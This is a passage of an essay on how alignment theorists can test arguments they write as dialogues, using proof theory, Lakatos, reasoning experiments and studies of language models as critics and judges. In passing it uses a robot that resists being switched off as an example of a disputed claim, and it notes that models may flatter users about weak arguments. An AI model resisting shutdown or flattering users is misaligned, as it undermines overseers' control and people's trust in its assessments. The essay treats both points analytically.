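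A weak critic creates the most false confidence when the author thinks the critic is strong, as can happen when the critic uses the right vocabulary and concedes gracefully. Tormala and Petty's participants gained no certainty from beating an attack they thought was weak, so an obviously foolish critic may be fairly harmless to the author.

Theorists can check for this by counting how often their claims fail. Someone who begins every dialogue 60% sure and writes critics as strong as the one in the table should see the claim survive 66% of the time and fail 34%. Claims would survive ten dialogues in a row less than 2% of the time, so a theorist whose claims have never failed has probably been writing weak critics.

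A writer who stops at the first convincing reply can make even a strong critic ineffective. Suppose a claim is false and every reply to the critic's best objection is bad, but each reply has a 20% chance of seeming convincing to a hopeful writer. A writer who tries up to ten replies, stopping at the first convincing one, has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) of finding one. False claims then survive almost as often as they do against the weak critic in the table. Byrnes's joke about "motivated stopping" describes this risk. Letting the critic attack the reply that seemed convincing would lower a false claim's chance of surviving.

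Publishing a dialogue makes the writer more committed to the view it defends. Vinson cites a 1956 experiment in which people who had stated an opinion publicly were more committed to it than people who had stated it privately. It is also tempting to treat an objection as answered because it was published with a reply.

Readers may also become falsely confident. Human Factors International, a design consultancy, advises companies that presenting both pros and cons seems to be one way to make customers confident in their opinions. This method works equally well whether the product is good or bad.

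A defender of Yudkowsky can tell anyone who raises the soft upper bound on AI timelines that *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* already covers it. But Karnofsky read the answer there and still disagreed.

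## When must the critic be someone other than the writer?

A mathematician who writes a proof alone, anticipating objections and checking every step, can usually trust the result even if nobody else has argued against it. If the same were true of arguments about AI, an imagined critic would be enough for a theorist.

### The Skeptic inside a proof

In *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction*, the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes (2015) describes a proof as a dialogue between two fictitious characters. Prover wants to establish a conclusion, and Skeptic wants to block it, though not by every possible means. Skeptic can grant the premises that Prover asks for, give a counterexample to a step, or ask for an explanation when Prover goes too fast.

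Prover may add a statement only if it must be true whenever the earlier statements are true. Suppose Skeptic grants that every robot in the lab is off and that this robot is in the lab. Prover can then say that this robot is off, and nothing Skeptic later learns about robots will provide a counterexample. If every step follows from the earlier statements in this way, Prover wins whatever Skeptic does. So the writer of a proof only has to check that each step follows, and doesn't have to guess what a particular skeptic would say.

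Skeptic's requests for explanation prevent proofs that are correct but useless. Without them, Prover could ask Skeptic to grant the basic axioms of number theory and then announce Fermat's Last Theorem. Skeptic could not find a counterexample to that step, since Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, but nobody would learn why the theorem is true.

In a written proof, only Prover speaks. Dutilh Novaes thinks Skeptic has become part of the method, because the rules of proof already require what Skeptic would demand. A commenter objected that proofs aren't literally dialogues, and that if the comparison is only a helpful way to think about them, it isn't very significant. Dutilh Novaes answered that a proof "is and is not a dialogue." Even if the comparison is only a helpful way to think about proofs, it explains that a mathematician can do Skeptic's job alone because the rules define exactly what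 the job is.

She developed the account in her 2020 book *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*. Its chapter *The Prover–Skeptic Dialogues* also discusses the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who was more interested in what happens before the rules are settled.

### A cube inside a cube

*Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) is a dialogue set in a classroom. The pupils have guessed that for any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube, for example, has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

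Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, set out the teacher's proof, which comes from the mathematician Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. There is now one face fewer, so *V* − *E* + *F* should be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
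3. Remove the triangles one at a time, in an order that keeps the total the same, until one is left. A triangle has 3 vertices, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The class then considers a cube with a smaller cube inside it. This has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as a single cube, so V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

A pupil called Delta protests that this is really two polyhedra, and compares it to a pregnant woman, who doesn't refute the claim that people have one head. Lakatos called this kind of defense *monster-barring*, which means redefining a term so that a counterexample no longer counts. The pupils try defining a polyhedron as a surface made of polygons, but a pair of triangular pyramids joined along an edge fits that definition and gives 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. They keep tightening the definition until a polyhedron is a system of polygons for which *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. The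 formula then has no counterexamples, but only because anything that violates it no longer counts as a polyhedron.

A better response is to find the step in the proof that fails for the nested cubes. It is step 1, because if you cut a face out of one cube, the other is still whole and you can't flatten it. Cauchy's argument had assumed that every polyhedron would flatten. The pupils can write that assumption into the theorem by limiting it to "simple" polyhedra, the ones that do flatten, whose faces have no holes. (The condition about holes deals with a different counterexample.) The opponent has changed the theorem, and the new version also gives a reason why the formula works where it does.

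According to extracts from *Proofs and Refutations*, the mathematicians Lhulier and Hessel both got the idea for the nested cube from mineral collections. Hessel mentioned lead sulphide cubes enclosed in translucent calcium fluoride crystals. So even in mathematics, people missed an assumption in a word they all thought they understood until someone looked at crystals. Lakatos wrote all his pupils' lines himself, but he didn't have to invent all their objections, because he was reconstructing a dispute between real mathematicians.

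### How much of this carries over?

Some alignment arguments contain mathematics, which the absorbed Skeptic can check as well as it checks anything else. Anyone who grants the setup of the coffee-robot example has to accept that the robot does better by pressing the button whenever it would lose more from the risk of being switched off than from pressing. But LeCun and Zador disputed the setup, not the arithmetic, and Skeptic grants the setup to get the game started. A theorist who checks only the deduction will therefore miss the real critics' objection.

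Most of the remaining steps are forecasts. "Designers will leave something important out of the objective" is probably true of some designers and false of others. A critic can always find a case where it fails, so the two sides have to argue about how common such cases are. Writers can also easily overestimate how likely a chain of forecasts is to hold. If an argument needs five independent steps and each is 90% likely, the chance that all five hold is only 59%, but a writer who examines them one by one may well accept them all.

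Undefined terms are a worse problem, because they make monster-barring easy. Suppose a theorist claims that any capable, goal-directed machine will resist being switched off. The critic describes a robot that fetches coffee reliably and lets anyone switch it off. The theorist replies that such a robot isn't really goal-directed. After a few exchanges like this, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing about the robots people will build. When one person writes both parts, the critic is likely to accept the reply, since both characters use "goal-directed" in the writer's sense. Lakatos would ask which step of the argument fails for the obedient robot, and add that step to the claim as a condition. Here the condition might be that the machine cares more about coffee it hasn't fetched yet than about anything it would lose by resisting.

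Even trained people disagree about counterexamples to definitions of everyday words. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 such counterexamples, for words like "friend", "game" and "neighbor". Each pair of judges agreed on between 57% and 78% of the cases. In one case, children played make-believe with no fixed rules. Four judges said this isn't a game, while the fifth thought it could plausibly be called one. Alignment terms like "agent" and "deception" are unlikely to be any easier. A lone writer who feels sure that a counterexample fails may only be reporting how they use the word.

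### Rejecting one's own argument

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think reasoning works best in conversation, so their theory predicts trouble for anyone who argues alone. A speaker can sensibly open with a fairly weak argument, because the listener will say what is wrong with it and the speaker can then improve it. The listener has to be more careful, since accepting a bad argument means being misled. The theory therefore predicts that people will be lax about the arguments they produce and strict about the ones they receive, at least when they disagree with the conclusion.

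It is difficult to compare how people judge their own arguments with how they judge other people's, because the arguments themselves usually differ. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, avoided this problem with a trick. They gave people online five short logic problems. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and explained their choice. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds.

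For one problem, the researchers falsely told participants that they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and explanation as somebody else's. The answer attributed to them was the right one if they had been wrong, and the most common wrong one if they had been right.

About half noticed, or later said they had, and the researchers left them out of the main results. In a second experiment, participants also gave a quick, intuitive answer before writing any explanation.

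| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Of the rest, rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% | 43% |
| Correct before and after seeing it as someone else's | 41%, then 62% | 43%, then 64% |

In the second experiment, having to justify their quick, intuitive answers did little to help participants correct them. Most kept their answers, and they were no more likely to drop a wrong one than a right one. A few minutes later, they rejected many of the same wrong answers when they thought a stranger had given them.

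There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this finding. Discover points out that the people who spotted the trick tended to be better at the problems, so the rest may not have been paying much attention. An alignment theorist would surely recognize a page of their own dialogue. Also, when participants rejected a wrong answer, they had the correct one in front of them, which the researchers had presented as their own. Some may have recognized the right answer without finding a flaw in the argument for the wrong one.

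The result also depended on the participants disagreeing with the argument's conclusion, since they believed they had chosen a different answer. That disagreement may have mattered more than whose argument it was. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a study in which people received equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, and the source didn't seem to affect how they judged the arguments.

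A theorist who rereads a dialogue after a month, pretending that a stranger wrote it, still agrees with its conclusion. To get closer to the experiment, they could pretend that an opponent wrote it and that they themselves hold the opposite view. They might copy out the theorist's lines, look for the first one they wouldn't grant a rival, and write down why. In the coffee robot example, that might be the line saying that designers leave things out all the time, which the theorist would hardly accept from someone arguing that designers always fix their mistakes. This suggestion is based on the experiment, but no one has tested it on dialogues.

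### A model that writes the critic's lines

A theorist can also ask a language model to play the critic. Its training data contains far more objections than any one person has read, and the theorist can return to the same topic with it as often as needed. But a model that writes the critic's lines well might be bad at judging a finished dialogue, or the reverse.

A model that speaks for real opponents should be able to state their view. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's instructions for its Claude models ask them to be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test when someone wants an opposing view. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company aims to treat opposing political views with equal depth. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports the scores Anthropic gave models for even-handedness: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for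 two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

These scores aren't results of an Ideological Turing Test. The graders were models, including Claude, and according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude and GPT-5 may have weighed the criteria differently. A model could also describe both sides in equal depth and still get both wrong. The direct test would be to ask people who hold a view whether a model had stated it as they would. Brand and colleagues did this with human writers, but no published study seems to have done it with models, for politics or for alignment.

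*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives a theorist another reason for caution. If a model already leans toward the theorist's conclusion, it may write a less persuasive critic than it otherwise would. The theorist could first ask the model, in a separate conversation, which side it finds more convincing.

The evidence is better on whether models can find counterexamples. Drucker and Mahowald had Claude Opus 4.5 attack a simple definition, repair it, attack the repair, and so on for ten rounds, which is close to builder/breaker with one model in both roles. Some attacks were very good. The model challenged the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun" by describing a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the evening. Poker is still a game, and all five human judges accepted the case. Other attacks were poor. When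 a definition of "neighbor" required close proximity, the model described a rural family whose nearest neighbor is two miles away, and the judges answered that two miles can be close in the country.

The human judges rated 60 cases and accepted 32% of them on average. The cases came from the first half of the exchanges, where the model did relatively well. The model rated 69% of its own opening attacks as valid, but only 17% to 30% of those in the second half.

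The definitions also got worse. In a longer version with three other models taking turns for fifty rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but accuracy, as rated by a model, stopped improving after about two rounds. The repairs turned into lists of special cases, as happens when a theorist answers every objection with another exception. Newer models may do better, but a writer who uses one as a breaker should probably take its first few objections seriously and be more suspicious of later ones.

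Models also tend to produce objections that fit almost anything. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) counted the complaints models made about academic articles. The lack of a clear research question or hypotheses came up 67 times, and too little discussion of earlier research 62 times. These complaints may well have been true of some articles, but a complaint that fits most articles is unlikely to show a theorist which premise is false. Asking the model for a specific case in which the claim fails should produce fewer such complaints.

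### A model that judges the finished dialogue

A theorist who has written both parts could instead ask a model whether the critic's objections are good. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tested how well models make such judgments. They collected 951 critiques of short arguments about AI safety, ethics, decision theory and other subjects where nobody can look up the answer. People experienced with such arguments rated each critique from 0 to 1, partly on how central its target was to the argument and how successfully it attacked that target. Models then rated the same critiques.

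One of the arguments claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

Premise 1 of this argument only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone with no moral views could accept it. A plausible but mistaken critique is that the argument fails because premise 1 already contains an "ought". A better critique is that premise 2 implies a moral claim, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three human raters gave the critique of premise 1 overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

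That was one of the model's largest errors, and models did much better on average. Cooper and colleagues took pairs of critiques of the same argument and checked whether a model ranked them in the same order as the main human rater. Each wrong order added the difference between the two human scores to the model's loss. The average loss per pair was 0.173 for random ratings and 0.080 for the best model, GPT-5. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's loss from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112.

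So a good model from 2025 avoided more than half the loss from guessing. It may have done this partly by recognizing styles. The long critiques that the researchers wrote were nearly always strong, while the model-written ones were disproportionately weak, partly because the researchers had picked ones that their best model judges disagreed about. A judge could therefore do fairly well by preferring long critiques that sound like Cooper and her colleagues. Cooper also rated nearly all the critiques, so a model's score mostly measures its agreement with one person.

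Drucker and Mahowald's results suggest how to read a model's verdicts. Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the counterexamples of which people accepted 32%. The published figures are detailed enough to work out what each verdict was worth:

| | Human judge accepted | Human judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Model rejected | 12 | 108 |

When the model accepted a counterexample, a human judge agreed only 47% of the time (84 out of 180). When it rejected one, a human judge agreed 90% of the time (108 out of 120). If this holds for dialogues, a theorist can use a model to throw out weak objections but shouldn't rely on it to confirm that an objection is strong, because a weak critic may then seem strong.

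A model may also flatter the person who asks. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) warns that because assistants are designed to be helpful, they can make weak plans feel stronger than they are. Cooper and colleagues worried that more capable models might judge critiques worse if their developers had trained them harder to please people, but newer models mostly judged them better. That result is reassuring about how models rank critiques, but it doesn't show how often a model flatters a user who asks about their own argument.

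A theorist can check whether a model is flattering them by submitting the same dialogue in two separate conversations, once as their own work and once as the work of someone they think is wrong. If the model rates the replies to the critic as good in the first conversation and bad in the second, its rating depends on what the user seems to want.

The tutorial also recommends having the model restate an argument in its strongest fair form before attacking it, and list any repairs separately. The list matters more to a theorist than to most users, because a model that fixes a gap without listing the fix, and then approves of the argument, hides the gap the theorist needed to find.

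It is still unclear whether any of this improves research. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), which compares models' and people's reviews of scientific papers, notes that it isn't known whether models are weaker than people at any important part of reviewing. There seems to be no experiment in which theorists revised an argument after criticism from a model and independent judges compared the two versions. In the comments under Carlsmith's essay, one user reported that he could check the gaps a model found but not whether it had missed any.

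### Alone, then with a model, then with an opponent

It makes sense to start with the critic who is easiest to get and save the hardest to get for last, though no one has compared this order with any other.

A theorist working alone can catch contradictions between their own beliefs, unsupported steps, and words that change meaning halfway through. Byrnes found his contradiction this way. If the theorist later rereads the dialogue as an opponent's work, they may also notice that some replies they found convincing when they wrote them are weak. But neither method will supply facts the theorist doesn't know, or raise doubts about something they have never thought to doubt.

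Next, the theorist can give a model the claim and the argument for it but not the dialogue, so that the model isn't steered toward objections the critic has already made. The model is most likely to add published objections that the theorist hasn't read. Cooper and colleagues' raters needed about 5 to 15 minutes for a short argument and critique, so checking ten objections would take between 50 minutes and two and a half hours. If a third were valid, as in the counterexample game, the theorist would end up with about three valid objections. That is worth an afternoon if the theorist does the checking instead of leaving it to the same model. The theorist should show the model the dialogue only after this step, and then ask which of the critic's lines are weak.

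A person who holds the opposing view can do things that neither of the others can be relied on to do. They can say when the critic's lines aren't what they believe. They can also keep rejecting a premise that both characters took for granted, even after a reply that the theorist finds decisive. When the two people differ mainly in how far they trust theoretical arguments, the theorist may have no other way to find out. The opponent should see the claim before the dialogue, for the same reason as in the test that scores predicted objections. They should see both before publication, while the theorist can still change sides without embarrassment.

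A theorist checking a calculation whose setup nobody disputes can often stop after working alone, and one exploring an idea in private can reasonably stop after the model. The critic has to be another person when the argument depends on a contested premise or an undefined term, or when the theorist wants to say in public that the other side's objections have been answered. Byrnes, for example, published a reply to Christiano's proposal without knowing what Christiano meant by it, and Christiano was the obvious person to ask.
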